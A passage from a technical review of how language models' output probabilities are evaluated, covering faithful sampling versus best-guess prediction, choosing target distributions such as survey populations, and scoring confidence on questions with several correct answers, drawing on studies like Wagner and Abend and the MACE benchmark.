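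In the three-part formula, a calibration loss of 0 under a strictly proper scoring rule means that the model's probabilities equal the group average. If the grouping loss is also 0, the group average equals the true probabilities for each prompt. Tasche shows that grouping loss is 0 exactly when the model's score retains everything in the input that bears on the outcome. In the two-coin example, the score must retain which coin it is. Even when both losses are 0, the model will match the wrong proportions unless the recorded answers come from the target distribution.

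Exact equality is too much to expect of a real model, but a small excess in log loss limits the error. The excess over the lowest possible log loss is a quantity called KL divergence. With natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that

$$d_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the same limit holds for averages over many prompts. An average KL divergence of 0.02 means an average total variation distance of at most 0.1. For the 50% forecast the KL divergence is about 0.193, which gives a limit of 0.31, just above the actual distance of 0.3. The difficulty is knowing the lowest possible log loss, which single recorded answers do not reveal. Dai and colleagues can compute KL divergence because they created the process that generates the outcomes.

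Faithful sampling does not guarantee calibrated confidence either. Consider a model that imitates the 70% coin perfectly, answering "heads" on 70% of calls and "tails" on 30%. If each answer is treated as a prediction of a new flip, it is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Always answering "heads" would be right 70% of the time, so the model gives up some accuracy to match the proportions. If it states 70% confidence in every answer, it is overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. It would be calibrated if it stated 70% when it answers "heads" and 30% when it answers "tails".

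A model that samples coin flips in the right proportions may still be poorly calibrated on factual questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercially available models, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Training a model to produce heads 70% of the time would not by itself change the confidence it states in a wrong date or name.

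## Choosing the distribution the model should follow

Every score for faithful sampling compares a model's answers with a target distribution, so somebody has to choose the target first. Suppose a user asks for a random city in a country that has three, one with 8 million people and two with 1 million each. It is unclear from the prompt whether every city should be equally likely, which makes the target a third for each, or whether the city should be the home of a random resident, which makes it 80%, 10% and 10%. A model that matches the second target exactly has a total variation distance of 0.47 from the first.

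### Six possible targets

| Target | Where the probabilities come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | The user's own numbers | Heads 30% of the time, tails 70% |
| Implied by the task | The purpose of the request | A random city, or the position of the right option in a quiz |
| Frequencies in text | How often people write each answer | The next word of a story |
| Chances of real events | How often each outcome occurs | How a coin lands |
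| Spread of opinion | How many people hold each view | Answers to a survey question |
| Single best guess | All the probability on the likeliest answer | The capital of Australia |

A target stated in the prompt is the easiest to justify, because the user supplied it. Identifying an implied target requires some reasoning about what the request is for. When a teacher asks a model to write quiz questions with four options, the right answer should appear in each position a quarter of the time, because otherwise pupils can gain marks by favouring one letter. The request for a random city is harder because its purpose could support either reading.

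For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model could follow any of several distributions. It could match the coin itself, but authors might write "heads" in 80% of the stories that contain a coin flip, 60% of people might expect heads on the next flip, and guessing heads every time would be right most often. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.8 matches the stories but slightly overestimates how often the coin lands heads.

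### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) traces many disputes about model probabilities to a confusion between two tasks. Distribution estimation means learning the probabilities with which some process generates data. Response prediction means returning one output for each input, judged only by its quality.

Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more than half the time. A model that completes a sentence about the flip follows the patterns of written text, and models tend to favour "heads" anyway. A model that predicts an unseen flip should say "heads" every time, because that is the most accurate prediction. For a user who wants the coin's actual odds, which can differ from both, Wagner and Abend argue that the sound approach is to have the model write the odds out.

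They then ask when an ideal model, one that reproduces its training text perfectly, would give token probabilities equal to the odds of the event, and work through three cases.

In one case, several strings describe the same outcome, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads". Their probabilities reflect people's preferred phrasing and give no information about the coin.

Suppose the writer of a text saw a coin flip and reports the result. The model's probabilities match the coin's odds if writers always report what they saw, but real writers leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

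In the remaining case, the writer did not see the flip and has to predict it. The probabilities then match the odds only if the writer knows the odds and picks an answer at random in those proportions. A writer who wants to be right has no reason to pick at random.

Small changes in wording can switch a model from one task to the other. The probability a model gives "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet" should match how often "are" follows them in text. If a prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should answer "are" nearly every time. Wagner and Abend point out that earlier researchers expected the two probabilities to be equal and treated the difference as a defect.

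Training pushes in the same two directions. Pretraining fits the model to the distribution of text. Reinforcement learning later scores individual responses, and the model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, so some probability usually remains on other responses.

### What it costs to match the proportions

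Accuracy and matching proportions conflict whenever one outcome is likelier than the others. Let a coin land heads with probability $p$, and let a model guess heads on a share $q$ of its calls, independently of the flips. The guess is right when both are heads or both are tails:

$$\text{accuracy} = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

For the 70% coin, accuracy is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which gives the earlier figures of 70% for always guessing heads and 58% for guessing in proportion. Accuracy increases with $q$, so always guessing heads maximizes it. As $q$ rises from 0.7 to 1, each increase of 0.1 adds 4 percentage points of accuracy and 0.1 of total variation distance from the coin's odds.

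When heads is the likelier side, the cost of matching is $(1-p)(2p-1)$:

| Chance of heads | Always guess heads | Guess in proportion | Cost of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

With two outcomes, guessing in proportion loses the most accuracy when the likelier one has a 75% chance. It loses none for a fair coin, where every policy is right half the time. With more than two outcomes, the chance that guessing in proportion is right is the sum of the squared probabilities. If four outcomes have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, guessing in proportion is right 30% of the time, while always guessing the most likely outcome is right 40% of the time.

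Wagner and Abend cite psychological research in which people add randomness to their choices even when trying to predict, which means people do not always make their best guess. A model that imitates human predictions therefore has a different target from one that makes the most accurate predictions.

The conflict affects only the answer. A model can output "heads" on every call and also give a 70% chance of heads, so the user gets both the most accurate guess and the correct odds.

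### Whether token probabilities can serve as confidence

Wagner and Abend use this conflict to criticize much of the research on calibration. Suppose a model's best answer to a factual question has a 70% chance of being right. An accurate model gives that answer on every call, so the answer's frequency is 100%. A researcher who treats this frequency as confidence will report overconfidence of 30 percentage points. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because an answer's frequency and its chance of being right are not supposed to be equal.

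One of their examples is a question about Mark Bils's birth date. One model replies with a date, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If that date is the best guess, both models should give it every time. The hedge expresses the second model's confidence, so the fact that the model always gives the same date does not show that the hedge is unnecessary.

On the opposing view, token probabilities are usable estimates of real chances, either directly or after a simple correction. Some earlier results support this view. Base models are reliably calibrated on short answers, and fitting a single temperature worked well for calibrating image classifiers. But the base model result also fits Wagner and Abend's account, because pretraining is distribution estimation. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that calibration is less reliable after further training fits their account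 as well.

But a number can be useful even if the model wasn't trained to produce it. If the answers a model gives on 70% of calls are right 70% of the time, on questions like those it will face in use, a user can rely on that frequency. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe this practical reading and separate it from the literal claim that a model has a degree of confidence. They think models may have states of confidence that the usual measures, including agreement among repeated answers, fail to detect. That doubt matters to research on honesty, which depends on what happens inside the model, but much less to someone who only needs to know how often the answers are right.

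Wagner and Abend count the common finding that models are overconfident as evidence for their account, but it is weak evidence because a model that has learned false information will also repeat wrong answers too consistently. Having models write out their confidence may not be an improvement. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that these written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, although one study they cite found them better than token probabilities.

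Wagner and Abend's argument is most convincing when it warns that a gap between frequency and accuracy need not be a fault in a model meant to give the best answer. The argument doesn't extend to tasks that require sampling. If a user asks for a 30/70 coin or a simulated survey respondent, a model that always gives the most likely answer has failed at the task. In such cases, Wagner and Abend would have the model write out the required probabilities, which leaves the sampling to other software.

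### People's judgments as the target

For questions on which people disagree, the shares of people who give each answer are an obvious target. Baan and colleagues found that a perfect copy of the human shares scored badly on expected calibration error. They propose that any model that reproduces those shares should count as perfectly calibrated. For each sentence pair, they measure the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares, the difference in how spread out the two are, and whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do. The language model RoBERTa chose the majority label for 74% of the pairs but ranked all three labels correctly for only 62%.

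A target estimated from votes has sampling error. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the share in a sample of 20 votes differs from the true share by about 9 percentage points on average, and in a sample of 100 by about 4. To find out how well a model could realistically do, Baan and colleagues drew two samples of 20 votes for each pair and scored each sample against all 100 votes, as if it were a classifier. The two samples had almost the same pattern of errors. RoBERTa's pattern was very different, with far more large errors, even after temperature scaling.

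Wagner and Abend object that the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is correct. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently. Around 60% of them will vote for the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a model that reports 60% confidence in the majority answer is very underconfident.

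Whether the objection applies depends on why people disagree. If they are making mistakes about a fact, their votes are evidence and the target should be the fact. If the question has no answer beyond how people read a sentence, the target should be the share of votes for each answer. Baan and colleagues chose data for which the second explanation is more plausible, because the annotators disagreed even under strict guidelines. According to Wagner and Abend, Baan and colleagues acknowledged the difference between confidence and variation among people in later work.

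### Opinions of a population

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from labels to opinions and values. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as a chosen population is. They contrast this with Overton pluralism, in which the model presents all reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, in which it takes on a perspective the user specifies.

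The researchers compared several base models with post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They used Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The distance from the answers of people in the United States rose after post-training, from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. The answers of Americans and Japanese people were only 0.26 apart, so even the base models were further from each country than the countries were from each other. On a personality questionnaire, the distance fell for one pair of GPT-3 models, but the researchers could not confirm that the two were a base model and its post-trained version.

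*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether the result depends on how a model expresses its distribution. It used 100 contentious questions from American surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. It prompted five models to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats, women or the people of one country. Some prompts also gave the group's real answers to five other questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the group's answers for GPT-4 and for two trivial strategies.

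| Method | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4's token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| GPT-4 writes a series of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Equal odds for every option | 0.363 |
| GPT-4's token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4 was better at describing the distribution of opinions than at sampling from it. Its unadjusted token probabilities, which determine its answers in separate calls, were worse than giving every option equal odds because they were concentrated on one or two options. All five models did between 9% and 44% worse when they wrote a series of answers than when they wrote percentages.

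That comparison somewhat overstates the problem with the series. Even thirty draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average, while written percentages have no sampling error. A series in one text also differs from separate calls, because each answer can depend on the earlier ones. The token probabilities are not affected by either issue, and they show the larger gap.

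Good written percentages are not a high standard either. On the American opinion and book questions, GPT-4's percentages had a distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the guesses of ordinary crowd workers. Meister and colleagues found little reassurance in this, because people are known to judge the other political party's views poorly. The models also relied on stereotypes. When told only to answer as Democrats, they gave "very unlikely to read" 13% on average, while real Democrats chose it 33% of the time. Showing the models examples of the group's real answers reduced that gap considerably.

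### Survey targets in 2026

Newer models show the same pattern. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on personality surveys and economic games. One method prompted a model repeatedly for individual answers and pooled them, and the other asked it once for the whole distribution. Both were scored by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. For opening moves in the games, on a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 had a distance of 26.7 when sampled and 8.9 when it wrote the distribution, and GPT 5.6 Sol had distances of 24.9 and 6.5.

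In a game where one player decides how much of $100 to give to another, all nine proprietary models were exactly the same distance from the human answers, 25.8. This would happen if every model gave the same amount on every call. Across nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models' answers had only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers.

Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reversed the pattern. It reached 93% of the human spread, and for opening moves in the games its distance was 16.9 when sampled but 32.3 when it wrote the distribution. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) explains that a model could reproduce every answer in a population and still assign them to the wrong people.

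The percentages a model writes can also disagree with the answers it gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models to answer questions from the World Values Survey as people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. On those questions, a model that always outputs its most likely token never gives the answer to which it assigned the highest percentage. Sampling at temperature 1 would sometimes produce that answer, though not necessarily as often as it should.

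Liu and colleagues also found a case where the target produced a misleading score. They ranked the countries by how closely one model's written percentages matched each country's opinions when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. It ranked so high because Mongolian opinions in the survey were spread almost evenly over the options. Written percentages also tend to be spread evenly, so they score well against any population whose opinions are evenly spread.

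A model can match a population overall and still be wrong about the groups in it, just as the average over two coins hid the error on each. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 52% of one and 48% of the other agree with a statement. A model that puts these figures at 90% and 10% still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found this kind of exaggeration in four models on American and international surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. Larger models were no better. Someone who used the simulated answers to choose which group to target with a product or message would have chosen the wrong group at least half the time.

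A model may also have seen the results of public surveys in training. *Beyond Averages* (2026) avoids this problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010, in which Korean shoppers bought instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced the general preferences under each promotion reasonably well but missed how much the quantities varied, especially the unusually large or small purchases.

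### One view per conversation

Wagner and Abend have a more basic objection to population targets. They imagine asking a model whether the Earth is flat or round, with a target based on a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. A model that samples faithfully from this target will tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and those users won't learn from the conversation that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer the model to tell everyone that most people think the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority believes otherwise.

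The objection holds even when the minority isn't wrong. If the question were about a tax that reasonable people disagree on, each user would still hear only one opinion, because the opinions vary only across conversations.

This is a strong argument when a person wants information or advice, and Sorensen and colleagues allow for it. Their Overton pluralism is close to the reply that Wagner and Abend recommend. They also warn that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and that random variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. However, a model that presents too many views can give a fringe belief the same standing as a well-supported one.

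Simulation is different because the researcher studies the answers as a group. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as testing a survey before sending it to real people, or modelling how a society behaves. If a researcher asks 1,000 simulated Americans whether the Earth is flat and each one gives a balanced summary of public opinion, the researcher gets 1,000 summaries instead of individual answers. About 100 of the simulated people should answer "flat", because about 10% of real Americans would. A model estimating whether the Earth is actually flat would be seriously wrong to give that a 10% probability.

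Some requests call for a single answer, so the model cannot respond with a summary of the possibilities. The right answer to a multiple-choice quiz question has to go in one position, and a user who asks for a random city wants one name. In these cases, sampling is the only way to vary the answers across responses, and it does not misinform the person who gets the answer.

Even a simulation must justify its choice of population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether the population should be all users, a local community or experts, that survey results can reflect existing inequalities, and that opinions change. Combining groups does not remove the problem. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) builds a national target by weighting models of separate communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, by their share of the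 population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which the paper calls a strong assumption that is hard to test.

### Writing down the target before testing

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends naming both the kind of pluralism and the group of people it refers to, because otherwise the claim that a model is "pluralistic" can't be tested. Being this specific helps with any target distribution. These steps take a few minutes and are best done before the first call to the model, because it is easy to find a target that makes the model look good once the answers are in.

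1. Describe the use. Note who will read the answers, and whether they will read one answer or the whole collection. If each reader needs a fact or a prediction, the target is the best guess, and a calibration test will be more useful than a sampling test.
2. List the acceptable answers. Decide how to count different wordings, refusals and answers that are not on the list.
3. Give each answer a probability and record where it came from. For a survey, include the population, the date, the weighting and any groups whose proportions must match separately.
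4. Name the most plausible rival target, such as population shares instead of equal odds for a random city, and give the reason for rejecting it.
5. Estimate the error in the target from the number of people or events behind it.
6. Calculate the scores of equal odds and of always giving the most common answer. If either score is close to 0, the question cannot separate a good model from a trivial strategy.

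Suppose 1,000 adults in a survey pilot chose among four options in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The researcher would record that the model stands in for respondents, that only the totals will be read, and that the target is therefore the survey's weighted shares, overall and by party. The record would also note that equal odds were rejected because the aim is to anticipate real answers. Sampling error puts the target at a total variation distance of about 0.02 from the true shares. Choosing each option with equal odds would give a distance of 0.2 from the target, and always giving the most common answer would give 0.6, so a model with a distance of 0.19 is hardly better than picking options at random.

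## Scoring confidence when several answers are correct

As the example of the two physics laureates showed, a model can look unsure just because it gives more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headaches. The question about the active ingredient in Tylenol has one right answer, acetaminophen, while the question asking for an over-the-counter headache drug has several.

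Suppose a model answers each of the two questions 20 times and is right 18 times on each. On the Tylenol question, all 18 right replies are "acetaminophen", so that answer has a share of 0.9. On the other question, 6 of the right replies are "acetaminophen" and 12 are "ibuprofen", so the shares are 0.3 and 0.6. The model is equally reliable on both questions, but judged by these shares, its answers to the second look much less trustworthy.

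### Five sources of confidence

Agreement is the share of replies that give the most common answer, counting replies with the same meaning as the same answer. Wang and colleagues draw 20 replies at temperature 1. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) instead uses the share of pairs of replies that match. Under either measure, a model that alternates evenly between two answers scores about 0.5, whether both, one or neither is correct.

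Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how widely the replies spread over all of them. If group $C_k$ has probability $P(C_k)$, estimated from counts or from the model's probabilities for the replies, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k)\,\log P(C_k)$$

The entropy of a set of replies is 0 when they all mean the same thing. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which five replies to a multiple-choice question are D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.922 bits. Wang and colleagues convert entropy into a confidence of $e^{-H}$. With natural logarithms, the same five replies have an entropy of 1.33 and a confidence of 0.26. If a model gives $k$ different answers equally often, its confidence is $1/k$, even if all of them are right.

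Sequence probability can be computed from a single reply. It is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, which adjusts for length. Suppose a model asked for a 1995 physics laureate starts with "Frederick" half the time and then continues with "Reines" with probability 0.98. The whole reply has probability 0.49, and its length-adjusted score is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$. This correct answer scores lower because the other laureate's name has the rest of the probability at the first token. The length adjustment reduces this effect, especially for longer names.

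Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in a single answer or in each of several candidate answers. Another method is to show the model the question and its answer in a second call and ask whether the answer is true. The confidence is then the probability the model assigns to the token "True", or the share of repeated calls that return "True".

Confidence scores based on agreement, semantic entropy or sequence probability require correct answers to share a fixed total probability. The answers need not share it when a model states its confidence in each one or judges whether each is true. A well-informed model could therefore give both acetaminophen and ibuprofen a probability of 1 of being correct.

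### More right answers, less confidence

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, MACE, to test how the number of right answers affects these methods. It has 12,000 factual questions in six domains: awards, political offices, regions of countries, types of number, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

Each question asks the model to name one thing that meets a condition, and the researchers varied the condition to control the number of correct answers. A question about who received an award in a single year might have one correct answer, and widening it to a five-year period might give four or six. For rivers and languages, they combined several in one question, such as asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through. Because the wording and subject matter stay the same, differences in difficulty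 affect the comparison less than they would with unrelated questions.

Most of the facts came from Wikidata, a public database. Automatic filters removed 92.4% of the data, mainly obscure or malformed entries. Ten experts then checked what was left, added missing answers and removed another 19% of the subjects.

The researchers tested 15 confidence methods on nine models released in 2024. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, with the main methods:

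| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Sequence probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Stated confidence, several candidates | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Probability of "True" | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

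When a question has more correct answers, a model is more likely to give one of them, but its answers agree with each other less. Confidence scores based on agreement therefore go from 3.3 points too high with one correct answer to 25.8 points too low with six. A researcher who tested only on single-answer questions would have chosen agreement, because it had the lowest expected calibration error of the 15 methods on those questions (0.086).

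Sequence probability falls because the model splits its probability among the correct answers, as the laureate example suggests. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token over its 20 most likely options and found that it rose from 1.22 for questions with one correct answer to 1.68 for questions with six, so the split is already present when the model chooses its first token.

The probability of "True" changes much less, but it is far too high on single-answer questions, and the gap between it and accuracy narrows mostly because accuracy improves. Plain stated confidence has the same problem. Asking for several candidates produces a large drop in confidence, perhaps because models divide their confidence among the candidates as if only one could be right.

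### Larger models and mixed questions

When the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by only 5.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model knowing more of the answers. A small model that knows only one of six laureates keeps naming that person, while a large model that knows several alternates among them. To check this, they counted the groups of replies whose summed probability was above 0.1 and found more of them in larger models.

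The rest of the evidence is less consistent. In GPT-4o, agreement was lower on questions with more such groups, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.82. In the large Llama the correlation was close to zero on six-answer questions, and in the small one it was positive. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than either Llama, but its agreement fell by only 7.9 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-4o. Knowledge alone can't determine the size of the drop, since a model may know six answers but give the same one every time, which would keep its agreement high.

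The drop also makes it harder to decide which answers to trust. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

Mixing questions that have different numbers of correct answers makes confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model splits its replies evenly between two right answers to one question, and gives a wrong answer 60% of the time to a question with only one right answer. Agreement scores the wrong answer at 60% and each of the two right answers at 50%, so the wrong answer ranks higher. For Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC of agreement fell from 80.2% on single-answer questions to 75.3% when Wang and colleagues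 pooled all four question types. The AUROC of sequence probability fell from 80.9% to 73.8%, and that of stated confidence with several candidates fell from 60.7% to 48.4%, slightly worse than chance.

These figures overstate the effect of mixing question types if right and wrong answers are also harder to tell apart within the multi-answer questions. Comparing the pooled AUROC with the AUROC for each question type would separate the two effects.

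### Adding up the likely answers

Wang and colleagues propose a correction called semantic confidence aggregation. Instead of taking the confidence of the most common answer, it adds up the probabilities of all the likely ones. The researcher samples replies, groups them by meaning, and gives each group the sum of its replies' probabilities. The final score is the total over all groups above a threshold $\tau$:

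$$P(C) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sum_{C:\,P(C) > \tau} P(C)$$

The table applies this to the headache question for three models whose only replies are "acetaminophen" and "ibuprofen". One column counts each answer once, which is the simplest version of the idea. The last column follows the published method, which adds up the probabilities of all 20 sampled replies, so the probability of a reply that appears ten times is added ten times.

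| Acetaminophen | Ibuprofen | Likeliest answer | Each answer counted once | Expected sum over 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Counting each distinct answer once removes the penalty for variety, so all three models get full confidence. The published sum counts repeats, so the penalty remains. In 20 samples, a reply with probability $p$ comes up $20p$ times on average and adds $p$ each time, for an average contribution of $20p^2$. The even split therefore scores half as much as the model that repeats itself, and measuring agreement would penalize it equally.

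This may be why the correction helps only modestly. Its AUROC for Llama-3.1-70B on the pooled questions was 76.7%, which was 1.4 points above agreement but down from 80.5% on the single-answer questions. It beat the existing methods on the largest Qwen model, but on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen the probability of "True" did better, at 77.0% against 73.8%. Its advantage probably comes from the token probabilities, which carry more detail than counts of 20 replies. The threshold made almost no difference.

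However, the scale of the probabilities matters. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing each group's sum by the total for all groups. Without a threshold, this gives every question a score of exactly 1, so the AUROC is 50%, no better than chance.

The published score can exceed 1, so it ranks answers but is not a probability of being right. Wang and colleagues describe their results as calibration, but AUROC does not measure whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To find out, a researcher would have to fit a mapping from scores to accuracy on labelled questions and test it on new ones.

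A high total means that the model puts most of its probability on a few replies. For factual questions, that is evidence, but not proof, that at least one of those replies is correct. A model that splits its replies evenly between Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia gets a total of 1 if each answer counts once, even though both are wrong. Because the total scores the question rather than any one answer, a right answer and a wrong one to the same question receive the same score.

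The total also discards the proportions. If the target were an even split, the three models in the table would need different corrections, but each model's probabilities add up to 1. The published version distinguishes them, but gives its highest score to the model furthest from the target.

### Asking whether the answer is right

An older approach avoids the competition between right answers by estimating the probability that a given answer is correct. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguished three kinds of probability: the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer, the probability of the word "True" when it follows the answer, and a confidence that the model writes out, such as "61%" or "medium". The first depends on how many other answers and phrasings the model could have produced. The other two refer to whether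 this answer is correct, so they can be high for several answers at once.

To test this, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with one right answer each. The training label for written confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, while the label for the "True" method was whether the individual answer was right. They then tested the model on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and on multiplication and division problems with one right answer. The table gives the mean squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), followed by the expected calibration error over bins with equal numbers of answers. Lower is better for both.

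| | Several right answers | One right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

Written confidence was clearly the best method on problems with several right answers and the worst on the others. But this may not be because it handles several answers better. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the multi-answer problems, so any method that had learned to expect mistakes would be underconfident on the latter. The probability of "True" was very underconfident there, although in principle it allows for several right answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the training problems. MACE's matched questions are a better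 test of the effect of extra answers.

Rescaling a model's confidence scores can make the answers compete for confidence again. Michael and colleagues asked models for a confidence in each multiple-choice option and rescaled the scores to sum to 1 if they didn't already. That is reasonable when exactly one option is right. If two of four options are right, and a model gives those two 0.9 each and the others 0.1 each, the total of 2 makes sense because there are two right options. Rescaling would cut the model's confidence in each of them to 0.45.

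Asking a model about its own answer can also bias the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers attributed to the user with their confidence in answers attributed to the model. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were attributed to the user but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. A researcher could therefore present the answer as someone else's and check on labelled questions whether this reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy.

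### Telling variety from ignorance

A model's replies can vary because it has learned several correct answers or because it hasn't learned any. Researchers call variation that comes from the question itself aleatoric uncertainty and variation that comes from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, give the example of asking for a way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. One reply might use exploding stars and another the bending of light by galaxies, and both would be right. A reply about the colour of moonlight reflected from asteroids would be made up. Semantic entropy puts these three replies in separate groups and treats them alike.

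Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, point out that methods for generating text also treat low confidence in different ways. Some sample more widely, as if several continuations were valid, while others discard low-confidence replies as likely mistakes. On mathematics and reasoning problems, they found that low confidence mostly indicated mistakes, and that sampling more widely at the least confident steps did not improve accuracy. Those problems have one final answer, so the findings may not apply to a request to name any suitable drug.

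One way to separate the two is to look at pairs of answers, as Johnson and colleagues did in training. Park and Cho use a version by Yadkori and others (2024) that needs only prompting. The model answers, sees its answer, and answers again. Dependence between the two answers again counts as a sign of ignorance, and mutual information measures it:

$$I = \sum_{c_1, c_2} p(c_1, c_2)\,\log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

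Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the meanings of the first and second answers. If a model chooses between two possible answers independently and with equal probability each time, every pair has a probability of 0.25 and $I = 0$. If it always repeats its first answer, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.5 each and $I = \log 2$, or about 0.69. This measure is weak because it assumes that a well-informed model's second answer doesn't depend on its first. A model that has learned both answers but always switches to the other one on the second turn also scores 0.69, which would wrongly suggest ignorance.

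Asking a model the same question again can't expose a mistake it makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but its AUROC at telling them apart was only 58% because the models repeated many misconceptions consistently.

*Uncovering Confident Failures* therefore compares replies across several models of similar size. It treats disagreement between models, beyond the variation among each model's own replies, as a sign of ignorance. This can reveal a wrong answer that only one model repeats, but not one that they all give. It can also wrongly signal ignorance when several answers are right. If one model always recommends acetaminophen and another always recommends ibuprofen, the method treats their disagreement as ignorance, although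 both answers are right.

Asking for every correct answer is sometimes simpler. Yang and colleagues wrote 2,042 questions that call for a full list, such as all the judges in a talent show's first season. A model that has learned the judges' names can give the same list each time, so its replies agree. They found that agreement still predicted which replies were right, while methods based on token probabilities did worse. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the top token's probability fell from 81.7% on general-knowledge questions with one answer to 69.6% on the list questions. Asking for a list therefore helps to establish what a model has learned, but it can't show which answer the model would give when asked for only one.

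### Running a test

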